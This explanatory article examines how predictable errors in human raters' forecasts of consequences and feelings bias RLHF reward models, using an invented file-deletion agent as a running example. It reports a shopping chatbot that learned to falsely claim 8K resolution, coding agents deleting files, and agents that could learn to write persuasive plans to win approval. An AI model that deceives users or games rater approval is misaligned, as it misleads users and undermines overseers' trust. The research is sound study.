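# Systematic errors when human raters judge AI actions by imagined consequences

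## What raters are asked to imagine

Many AI systems learn how to behave partly from people's judgments. A developer shows someone an answer from a chatbot, a command that a software agent (a program that operates a computer on a user's behalf) is about to run, or a clip of a robot at work, and asks how good it is. Research papers call this person a rater, annotator, labeler or evaluator. Very often the rater has to answer before the action has had any consequences, so the score rests on a forecast. For example, the worth of advice about a purchase depends on how the purchase turns out. Psychologists have long studied how people make such forecasts and have found some predictable mistakes. When many raters make the same mistake, the system trained on their scores learns it.

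### From a judgment to a trained system

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, raters judge outputs, and the developer uses their judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly raters would rate a new output. Third, the developer trains the language model through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them without needing a rater, and the training shifts the language model toward outputs that score well.

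Raters either score a single output, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or choose the best of two or more outputs. Lambert describes choices as the common practice, with scores often kept as side information. Some rating forms let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers may still use only the choice itself for training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human rankings to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

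With robots and games, raters watch behavior instead of reading text. A trajectory is the sequence of situations an agent encounters and actions it takes, and a segment is a short piece of one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of segments from simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. They first read a task description of a sentence or two, then spent three to five seconds on each pair on average. They could pick the better segment, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

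To get from choices to a reward model, the developer has to assume something about how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call this assumption a preference model. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R_A − R_B))

Here R_A and R_B stand for what options A and B are worth to the rater; for a segment, this is usually the sum of the rewards along its steps. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor β sets how closely choices follow worth. At β = 0 the rater flips a coin, and at a very large β the better option wins nearly every time. If β(R_A − R_B) equals 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time; if it equals 4, 98%. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the units of R take up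 the slack. (Ouyang and colleagues also have a β in their training formula, but there it is the weight of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.)

Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. They fit the reward model by adjusting its estimates of R until the rule assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters actually made. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is far better.

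The rule does not separately represent what the rater thought would happen. A rater who expects the wrong consequences misjudges the option's value, and the fitting procedure treats the resulting choice like any other preference.

### Results now and results later

How much a rater has to imagine depends on the task. In an example from Lambert, a user asks a chatbot for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Anyone can check the answer by reading it, and a simple program can check it too. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers now often use a program instead of a rater to supply the reward. In *RLHS* (2025), by contrast, Liang, Hu and colleagues study a chatbot that gives shopping advice and can see product specifications that the customer cannot. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution can say right after the conversation whether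 the chatbot seemed helpful, but learns whether the advice was good only after getting the television. In their experiments with simulated customers, training on the immediate ratings produced a chatbot that claimed televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

For software agents, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, given the end state. That works well for a booking or a completed form. It works less well when an agent deletes files to free up disk space, because the end state is exactly what the user asked for, and if somebody needed one of those files, it may take weeks for anyone to notice. Harm on the way to a good-looking result is common enough to measure. In the experiments of *RLVP* (2026), an agent trained with a penalty on destructive actions took a sixth as many of them as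 one trained on outcomes alone, and still issued more productive commands overall.

In robot training too, raters can see some outcomes and have to imagine others. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model that takes an instruction and one or two videos, and predicts how much progress the robot has made, whether it succeeded, and which video satisfies the instruction better. For "put the cup on the shelf", the last frame shows whether the robot succeeded. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table as a task whose reward is hard to write down. A rater can see that the table is clean at the end of the clip, but not whether the cleaning fluid will dull the varnish over the next month.

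A rater gives a foresight rating before the consequences are known and a hindsight rating after seeing them, whether real or simulated. The same television advice can therefore receive both. Liang and colleagues formalize this distinction. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects given their own beliefs after talking to the AI, and what the AI said can influence those beliefs. Hindsight value is the expected benefit under a world model, a model that predicts what follows from an action, which the developer can keep from seeing the conversation. Hindsight value is therefore also a prediction, but it comes from the world model instead of the rater. Real hindsight has its own problem, because knowing how a decision turned out biases how people judge it.

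Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked their contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They replaced it with narrower questions, many of which a contractor could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output contained violent content. But the new list also included an item for harmful advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that without imagining a person who follows the advice.

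### Two forecasts in one score

A foresight rating combines forecasts of how likely each consequence is and how good or bad it will be. Lambert traces the idea that a sound decision needs both to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advises weighing "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability" of its happening. In modern terms, an action's expected value is the probability of each possible consequence times its worth, summed over all of them.

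Take an agent that is tidying a disk and proposes to delete a folder of old files. If nobody needs them, the deletion saves the user 10 minutes. With probability p somebody does need them, and the loss costs 300 minutes of repeated work. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) The expected value in minutes is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 300 = 10 − 310p

which turns negative once p is above 10/310, or about 3.2%. Say the true p is 5%. The deletion is then worth −5.5 minutes on average and the agent should leave the folder alone. A rater who believes that p is 2% arrives at +3.8 minutes and approves. An error of three percentage points about a rare event has reversed the verdict.

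A rater can also reach the wrong verdict with the right probability. Someone who correctly puts p at 5%, but imagines that a lost file wastes 150 minutes instead of the actual 300, gets 9.5 − 7.5 = +2 minutes and also approves. At a p of 5%, any imagined loss below 190 minutes leads to approval. The approval looks the same in the data whichever estimate was wrong, but telling raters how often people need old files would help only those who misjudged the probability.

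Under the choice rule, a mistaken belief about p can look like a firm preference. Let A be deleting the folder and B be leaving it alone, with B worth zero, and let β be 0.5 per minute. A rater with correct beliefs picks deletion about 6% of the time. A rater who believes p is 2% picks it 87% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many such choices will estimate the value of deletion at about +3.8 minutes.

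Losses of this kind do happen. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reported that an agent deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Neither story helps much with estimating p, because newspapers don't count the deletions that go fine. If the true p is 5%, then out of 100 deletions, 95 go fine and save a total of 950 minutes, while the other five lose a total of 1,500, yet a rater who has watched a dozen deletions may well have seen none go wrong.

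### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by collecting more ratings, but this reduces only some kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item in no particular direction, from systematic error, which departs from the target in a consistent way. A systematic error that most raters have in common is a shared error. If each rater's estimate is the true value plus a shared error b plus an independent random error of typical size s, the average over n raters is off by b plus a random part of about s/√n. Going from one rater to a hundred cuts the random part to a tenth but leaves b unchanged.

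Suppose a hundred raters judge the file deletion, and their guesses at p scatter in a bell curve around the true 5%, with a standard deviation of two points. About 19 of them guess below 3.2% and approve, so the majority is right. If the guesses center on 2% instead, with the same scatter, about 73 approve and the majority is wrong. With a thousand raters, a wrong majority would be even more likely.

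Agreement between raters also gives little warning of error. If the guesses centered on 1%, two raters picked at random would agree 77% of the time, compared with 70% in the group that had it right. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that annotators who all agree may all be wrong. The 73% agreement at OpenAI measures how consistent the contractors were and doesn't show how often they were right.

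Reward models can tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained with a quarter of its preference labels randomly corrupted still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test on which guessing gives 0.5, and stayed competitive with a model trained on clean labels. When every label was random, the score fell to 0.532. The models also held up well when the researchers shifted labels systematically, so an error isn't damaging merely because it is consistent. The choice rule depends only on the difference R_A − R_B, so an error that raises both options by the same amount cancels out. The errors to worry about are those that favor one kind of action over another. For example, raters who underestimate rare losses will consistently favor deleting folders over leaving them alone, and a system trained on their judgments can learn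 to seek out the actions they overrate.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tired or distressed raters. If the effects of their state are independent and centered on a stable preference, they behave like extra noise and shrink as the data grows. A lasting shift in one direction remains in the reward model, even if the raters never influence each other. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure the size of the shift. The algebra also applies to forecasts of consequences, but the size of b has to be measured for any given group of raters.

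Whether raters' errors average out also depends on what one averages. Suppose nine of ten raters put p at 1%, and the tenth, who once lost a thesis chapter this way, puts it at 41%. Their mean estimate is 5%, which is correct, yet they vote nine to one for the deletion. A developer who had asked for their probabilities and averaged those would have left the folder alone.

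## Errors in predicting what an action will cause

To judge whether an agent should delete a folder of old files, a rater needs some idea of how often people turn out to need such files, but hardly anyone has kept count. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer questions like this by simulating the situation in their heads. They judge an outcome likely if it comes up easily, and unlikely if they can reach it only through odd coincidences. This heuristic, or mental shortcut, often works because common events are usually easy to imagine. It fails when something other than frequency makes an outcome easy or hard to picture.

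In their own experiments, people imagined how a past event could have gone differently. Two groups of about 60 students read about a Mr. Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left the office early. The students then completed the thought "If only..." as his family might have. When the route was unusual, 33 of the first answers changed the route and two changed the time. When he had left early, 16 changed the time and eight changed the route. Nobody wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds sooner. People undid the accident by replacing an unusual detail with a normal one, and they rarely added an unusual detail.

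Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that the same habit would distort forecasts, but noted that research was lacking. A rater who imagines the deletion will probably start with a normal one, in which the files are deleted, the disk has more room and nobody notices. To imagine a loss, the rater has to add something unusual, which lowers their estimate of p, the probability that somebody needs a file, and raises the score. Later experiments tested several errors of this kind, mostly on students, doctors and professional forecasters, so applying the findings to people who rate AI relies on analogy.

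### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record didn't change. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, which made no further difference.

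Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argues that the effect occurs because people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true, check how well the evidence fits, and give less thought to the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes someone treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) lists demonstrations with elections, sports, psychiatric case histories and people's expectations of their own performance. In the earliest, participants explained why a patient might later have done something, such as killing himself or giving money to the Peace Corps. They then thought that event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical.

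Imagining the same scene repeatedly can strengthen the effect. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine pleasant, unpleasant and neutral meetings with people they knew, in familiar places. A day later they imagined some of these scenes once and others four times, and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5. Unpleasant scenes averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times, and pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81. Neutral scenes averaged 2.66 and 2.79, a difference small enough to be chance. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* reports a similar overall rise, from 2.60 to 2.93. The ratings measure plausibility, a looser notion than probability, and nobody checked whether the meetings took place.

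The direction of the error depends on what the rater pictures. A rater who imagines the user working normally with a tidier disk will put p too low and approve. One who has just read about the agent that deleted 48,000 files can easily picture a ruined week and may put p too high and reject. If Szpunar and Schacter's result applies here, dwelling on the ruined week should have more effect than dwelling on the tidy disk, because a ruined week provokes stronger emotion in most people.

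Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*). Suppose deleting an old file would cause an accounting program that reads it once a year to produce wrong totals. A rater who tries to imagine this and struggles may become more confident that the deletion is safe.

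### Detailed stories and unlisted possibilities

Adding detail to a prediction cannot make it more likely. An earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood is one way for a deadly flood to happen in North America, so it cannot be more probable than a deadly flood there from any cause. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the more detailed event to be more probable, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

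In one study, 245 students estimated the chances of events in the coming year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The geometric mean was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Professional forecasters also rated the more specific event as more likely. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance to a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations.

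Much of this error seems to come from the causal link between the two conditions. Of 115 students asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age referred to a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%.

In a preregistered study with 1,032 participants, Wong, Cheng and Feldman reran another of the original problems. It describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and people tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The effect replicated for Linda but not for a second character, James. Both problems rely on how well a label fits a personality, so the replication provides little evidence about causal stories like the flood. Paying people for correct answers helps only a little. *The effect of incentivization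 on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. If 40% of people answer correctly without payment, about 48% would do so with it.

For the file deletion, a specific story about a loss can produce a higher p than a general question about losses. Suppose a rater who would put the chance of any loss at 2% instead reads about a monthly backup script that stops because it can't find a file in the folder. If the story multiplied the estimate by 1.4, as with the flood, p would be 2.8% and the rater would still approve, because the break-even point is about 3.2%. If the story multiplied the estimate by 3.4, as with the forecasters, p would be 6.8% and the rater would refuse. Nobody knows which ratio, if either, holds for software. A detailed story of success lowers p instead.

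The counterpart to this error is that people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains both by assuming that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. "Unpacking" a description into specific cases usually brings more evidence to mind and raises s. Say "nobody needs the files" has a support of 98 and "somebody needs one" has 2, which gives a p of 2%. Now replace the second description with three cases: a tax auditor asks for receipts (1.5), a colleague's document links to one of the files (1) and a script reads one (1.5). Their support adds up to 4, p rises to 4/102 or 3.9%, and the rater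 now rejects the deletion without having learned anything about this particular folder.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. The first group gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a probability of 31%, and the second gave it 16%.

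In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% although only one of the four could happen. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages came to 99%. So asking "will anybody need these files?" or "will nobody need them?" might make little difference, while spelling out who might need them could make a large one. (The two-way result doesn't always hold. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%.)

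The effect also influenced decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned four more causes, including bleeding around the brain, 32% did. Both descriptions said many diagnoses were possible.

People are poor at noticing gaps in a list. *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to omissions from a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. They also judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects, which suggests that a longer list mostly helps when it adds possibilities the rater would otherwise have missed.

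Suppose there are 25 independent ways for somebody to need one of the old files, each with a probability of 0.2%. Together they give a p of about 4.9%. A rater who thinks of ten of them arrives at 2% and approves. A rater has to think of 17 to get the verdict right, because 16 give only 3.15%, just short of the break-even point. Adding more raters won't fix this, since most people will think of the same few obvious cases.

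Listing many small probabilities might also lead raters to underestimate the overall risk. In earlier experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves reanalyzed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low estimates accounted for much of the effect. A developer who shows raters 25 risks at 0.2% each would therefore do well to check whether any raters put the overall risk at only 0.2%.

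### Plans that go as intended

People tend to expect plans to work out. One form of this is the planning fallacy, in which people think they will finish a task sooner than they do, even when similar tasks have run late before. In the best-known experiments, published in 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. Raters usually judge somebody else's plan, so they may be less prone to this error. A user who has asked an agent to clean up a disk, and wants the job done, may be more prone to it than a contractor paid by the hour.

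Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of failed plans applies to either of them. Each step of a plan will probably work, so it is sensible at every point to expect the next step to succeed, but the chance that at least one fails can still be high. They also observed, informally, that how plausible a story seems depends much more on its weakest step than on the number of steps.

In another invented example, the agent plans to find the old files, check that no program is using them, check that copies exist elsewhere, delete them and confirm that the disk has more room. Each step works 99% of the time, and we make the harsh assumption that a failure at any step leads to a lost file. The chance that all five steps work is 95.1%, so p is about 4.9%. A rater who judges the plan by its riskiest step would put p at 1% and value the deletion at +6.9 minutes, when its actual value is −5.2 minutes. With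 20 such steps, the true risk would be 18%, but the rater would still estimate 1%.

Tversky and Kahneman also argued that a plan usually succeeds in one way, through a series of likely steps, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. People who judge by imagining scenarios will therefore judge success more likely than failure even when the two are equally probable. This fairly clearly implies that raters will score actions with several steps too high, and that the error will grow with the number of steps. Comparing a plan with the record of similar plans, or imagining that it has already failed, may reduce the error.

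### Consequences that arrive late

Kahneman and Tversky also suspected that when people mentally simulate events, they favor stories with dramatic turning points and underestimate the effects of gradual change. People can also have trouble with delays, as in Sterman's well-known experiments on stock management. Players ran one part of a simulated supply chain in which goods took weeks to arrive. When stocks ran low, they ordered more, paid too little attention to the goods already on their way, and later had far too much. Because orders affected the stock and the stock affected the next orders, a small change in demand could grow into large swings.

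A cleanup agent can get into a similar loop. Suppose the folder holds a program's cache, the files it keeps so that it doesn't have to download them again. Each Monday the agent deletes the cache, which frees up space and saves the user 10 minutes. During the week the program downloads everything again, which fills the disk and makes the user wait 15 minutes. The user loses five minutes a week, or 260 a year, but a rater who sees only a clip of each Monday's cleanup records a 10-minute gain 52 times.

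Even after seeing the results, people can misjudge which action caused them. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video game players command one side in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between attack and defense. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for attack and another how many for defense, and neither was always right. Everyone played six games and saw the final score at the end of each.

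In this game, the timing of the defense mattered most. Players scored best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, while the timing of attacks had a smaller effect. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defense. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. The statistical evidence for this dependence on the previous result was fairly strong (p = 0.002, where a low value means the pattern would be unlikely if only chance were at work). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players linked losing with too little defense and held back aircraft as the most obvious remedy.

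The study was small, and the best strategy was only the one that scored highest in the games people played. Parakh and Feigh also inferred the misattribution from the players' moves, without analyzing what the players thought had gone wrong. And the players were revising their own decisions, whereas a rater scores someone else's. Still, a rater who reviews a long trajectory faces much the same problem. If an agent deletes a folder at step 3 and a report fails at step 40 because a file is missing, the rater may mark down step 40. The deletion then keeps its good score, and the agent learns to run reports less often.

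### When the agent supplies the story

Many software agents write out a plan before they act. An agent that proposes deleting some files might explain that they are more than two years old, that no program has them open, and that deleting them will free 40 gigabytes, enough for the update the user wants to install. A rater who reads this plan no longer has to imagine what will happen, because the plan already describes a successful outcome.

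Each of the errors above is a reason to expect such a story to raise the score. The rater checks the plan by supposing that one step has worked and asking whether the next one follows. This is the kind of temporary assumption that, according to Koehler's review, causes overconfidence. The plan describes success in detail but omits most of the possible failures. It also contains no unlikely step, as Kahneman and Tversky say a convincing scenario shouldn't. They add that intermediate steps can make an outcome seem more probable when the way to reach it wasn't obvious, as it often won't be to a rater who knows little about file systems.

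These experiments did not use plans written by AI, so it is an inference that a fluent plan biases raters. The students in Szpunar and Schacter's study also made up their own scenes, while a rater reads one the agent has written. That difference may not matter much, since Tešić and Hahn cite several lines of research in which merely giving people an explanation for something made them more confident in it.

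Some increases in confidence are justified, though. If the agent correctly reports that it searched every project on the computer and found no reference to the files, p really is lower. To separate justified confidence from bias, a developer could give two groups of raters the same facts about a deletion, one as a plan in connected prose and the other as a plain list, and ask both groups to estimate p. If the group that read the prose gave a lower estimate, the difference would be due to the way the plan was written.

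If the bias exists, training could make it worse. A reward model fitted to the ratings would score deletions with smooth plans highly, so the agent would learn to write smoother plans whether or not its deletions became safer. An agent that listed the ways its plan could fail would give raters a better basis for estimating p, but according to support theory, the list would also make those failures seem more likely, so the agent would tend to get lower scores.

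## Errors in predicting how much an outcome will matter

A rater who knows how likely somebody is to need a deleted file still has to judge how bad the loss would be. In the file example, the loss means 300 minutes of repeated work, but most raters will probably imagine how upset the user would be to find the file gone rather than count minutes. Psychologists call a prediction of future feelings an affective forecast. They test these forecasts by asking people how an event will make them feel, then measuring how people feel after it happens.

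### Four parts of an affective forecast

Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2003) divides these predictions into four parts: valence (whether the feeling will be good or bad), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration. People are usually right about valence, especially for kinds of events they have experienced before. In a simulated dating game, every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning a date than after losing one, and winners were happier on average.

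People also tend to know which emotion to expect. In an experiment by Robinson and Clore, participants read descriptions of pictures and correctly predicted that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than kissing lovers would, and that a filthy toilet would disgust them more than the wolf would.

The most common error in predicting the intensity and duration of feelings is the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect them. Researchers have found it in sports fans, dieters, people with snake phobias and people waiting for the results of HIV tests. Many of these studies measured feelings only once, so it is unclear whether people misjudged intensity or duration. A fan who is less happy on Sunday than predicted may have enjoyed Saturday's win less than expected, or may have enjoyed it as much as expected but got over it sooner.

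Raters can tell whether an outcome is good or bad more easily than they can judge how much it matters. Everyone knows that losing a needed file is bad, but weighing that loss against 10 minutes saved requires estimating how bad it would be.

### Why people expect feelings to last

To test the impact bias, Wilson, Gilbert and three colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent university post. For the first five years, they predicted an average of 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it, a gap of about 2.5 points. Among former assistant professors whose decision had come within the past five years, those who got tenure averaged 5.2 and those who didn't averaged 4.7, a gap of about 0.5. The assistant professors' predictions for years six to ten were roughly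 right.

This comparison has weaknesses. Only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, and they were not the people who made the forecasts. Perhaps those who would have minded most worked hardest and got tenure.

An experiment with job interviews avoids the second problem, because the same students made the predictions and then got the bad news. Wilson and Gilbert use it to illustrate immune neglect. They argue that people have mostly unconscious habits for explaining away bad news, a "psychological immune system", and fail to allow for these habits when they make forecasts. The 39 students applied for an attractive job testing consumer products. About half faced a single interviewer, who asked questions that had little to do with the job. The rest faced a panel of three, who asked relevant questions and could reject an applicant only if they all agreed.

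Both groups predicted that a rejection would lower their happiness by about two points and that it would still be about that low 10 minutes later. All of them were then rejected. Happiness fell by 0.4 points after the unfair interview and 0.7 after the fair one. Having someone to blame then helped in a way the students hadn't predicted. Ten minutes later, those with the unfair interviewer were back to normal, while the others were 1.3 points below it.

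Focalism is the tendency to think about an event by itself and forget how much else will be going on. It applies to good and bad events alike, so unlike immune neglect, it can explain why people also overestimate how long they will enjoy good news. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, studied 27 football fans at the University of Virginia, who made predictions two months before a game. Fans in the control group expected to be 1.4 points above their usual happiness, on a nine-point scale, the day after a win. Their team won, but the next day they were 0.1 points below their usual happiness. Other fans, who had first written down what they would be doing on a day soon after the game, predicted a rise of only 0.1. In a separate study, students at two universities listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, and only three of their 283 answers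 mentioned the game.

A rater who imagines a user finding a file missing can make both errors. They may picture the moment of discovery but not the meetings and meals that follow it, or the user deciding that the missing report needed rewriting anyway.

### The dispute over how people read the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers word their questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event. If so, researchers are comparing predicted feelings about the event with reports of general happiness.

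In one study, 394 students who favored a candidate in the 2008 US presidential election predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his victory. The two groups gave almost identical answers. After the election, some students reported their general happiness. By that measure the predictions had been too extreme, since Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted and John McCain's were less unhappy. Others reported how they felt about the result. By that measure McCain's supporters had been accurate, and Obama's had slightly underestimated their happiness. Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result and at 0.30 with general happiness (1 would be a perfect correlation).

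In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who got the general question said they thought it was about the election result. In another experiment, Levine and colleagues added two questions to make clear that they were asking about overall mood. Among students who then got a disappointing exam grade, the average error fell from 1.9 points to 0.6 on a nine-point scale.

They also combined 84 earlier studies in a meta-analysis and measured the gap between predicted and actual feelings in standard deviations (Hedges's g), where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap was 0.80 when researchers had asked about general feelings after a delay and 0.16 when they had asked immediately. For feelings about the event itself, it was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately.

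Wilson and Gilbert strongly disputed the meta-analysis in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, combined conditions meant to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues had counted even a two-minute pause or a few filler questions as a delay, but Wilson and Gilbert thought people would still have the event in mind. By their recalculation, the overestimate of feelings about an event rose to 0.53 after a delay. Immediately after the event it rose to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also suggested that focalism could explain the misreading, since people who expect an event to affect them strongly may assume that the question is about it.

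In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied that they had never denied the bias. They wrote that even with the proposed changes, the error was largest when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay. They also found that students who cared more about the election were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against the focalism explanation.

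A new experiment tested the effect of timing. In it, 94 people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article and averaged 4.3 immediately afterwards, 3.4 after some filler questions and 2.9 after a neutral two-minute video, so a short delay does matter. The gap between 4.9 and 4.3 was not statistically significant, but it was in the usual direction, toward overprediction, and with about 90 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small bias.

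Two of the same researchers, Lench and Levine, later ran a larger test with colleagues, reported in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019). They asked 643 students to predict how they would feel two days after getting an exam grade. On nine-point scales, the students overestimated the intensity of their feelings about the grade by 0.36 points, the grade's effect on their mood by 0.55, and how often they would have those feelings by 1.16. The traditional question about feeling "in general" produced an error of 2.02. When 706 Americans forecast their feelings about the 2016 presidential election, they were again most accurate about intensity, and their overestimate of the effect on mood grew with time.

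The two sides still disagree about whether, and by how much, people overestimate the intensity of their feelings about an event. But both accept that people overestimate how much an event will occupy their thoughts and affect their general happiness. A rater may therefore judge fairly well how annoyed a user will be when remembering the lost file, but overestimate how much that annoyance will affect the user's happiness over the month.

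Mood may also be the wrong measure of a loss. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who have lost a child may, years later, be in much the same general mood as before, but nobody would conclude that they should be less careful with their other children. Similarly, a lost report takes 300 minutes to redo, however quickly the user's mood recovers. The impact bias affects a rating only to the extent that the rater judges the loss by imagined feelings.

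### What an exaggerated loss does to a score

Suppose that p, the probability that somebody needs one of the files, really is 2%. The deletion is then worth 9.8 − 6 = +3.8 minutes and the agent should go ahead. A rater who has the right p, but to whom the loss feels twice as bad, as if it cost 600 minutes, gets 9.8 − 12 = −2.2 and rejects a good action. Doubling the loss lowers the break-even probability from 3.2% to 1.6%. (The factor of two is only an illustration. None of these experiments measured feelings in minutes.)

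The verdict changes only because the rater exaggerates the loss more than the gain. If the 10 minutes saved also felt like 20, the total would be +7.6, twice the correct value, and the rater would still approve. The professors did exaggerate the loss more. They were 1.3 points too pessimistic about failing to get tenure and 0.7 points too optimistic about getting it. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues propose that losses feel less bad than people expect because people find ways to rationalize them. But the football fans greatly overestimated a pleasure, so the imbalance may not hold for every kind of event.

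Comparing two options side by side can also lead people to exaggerate how much the difference between them will matter. Wilson and Gilbert describe first-year students who were about to move into college houses that the university assigned at random. On a seven-point scale, the students predicted an average happiness of 6.0 in the desirable houses and 3.4 in the undesirable ones. A year later, the averages were 5.5 and 5.4. The students had focused on what differed between the houses, such as location and looks, and neglected what would stay the same, such as their roommates, who would move with them.

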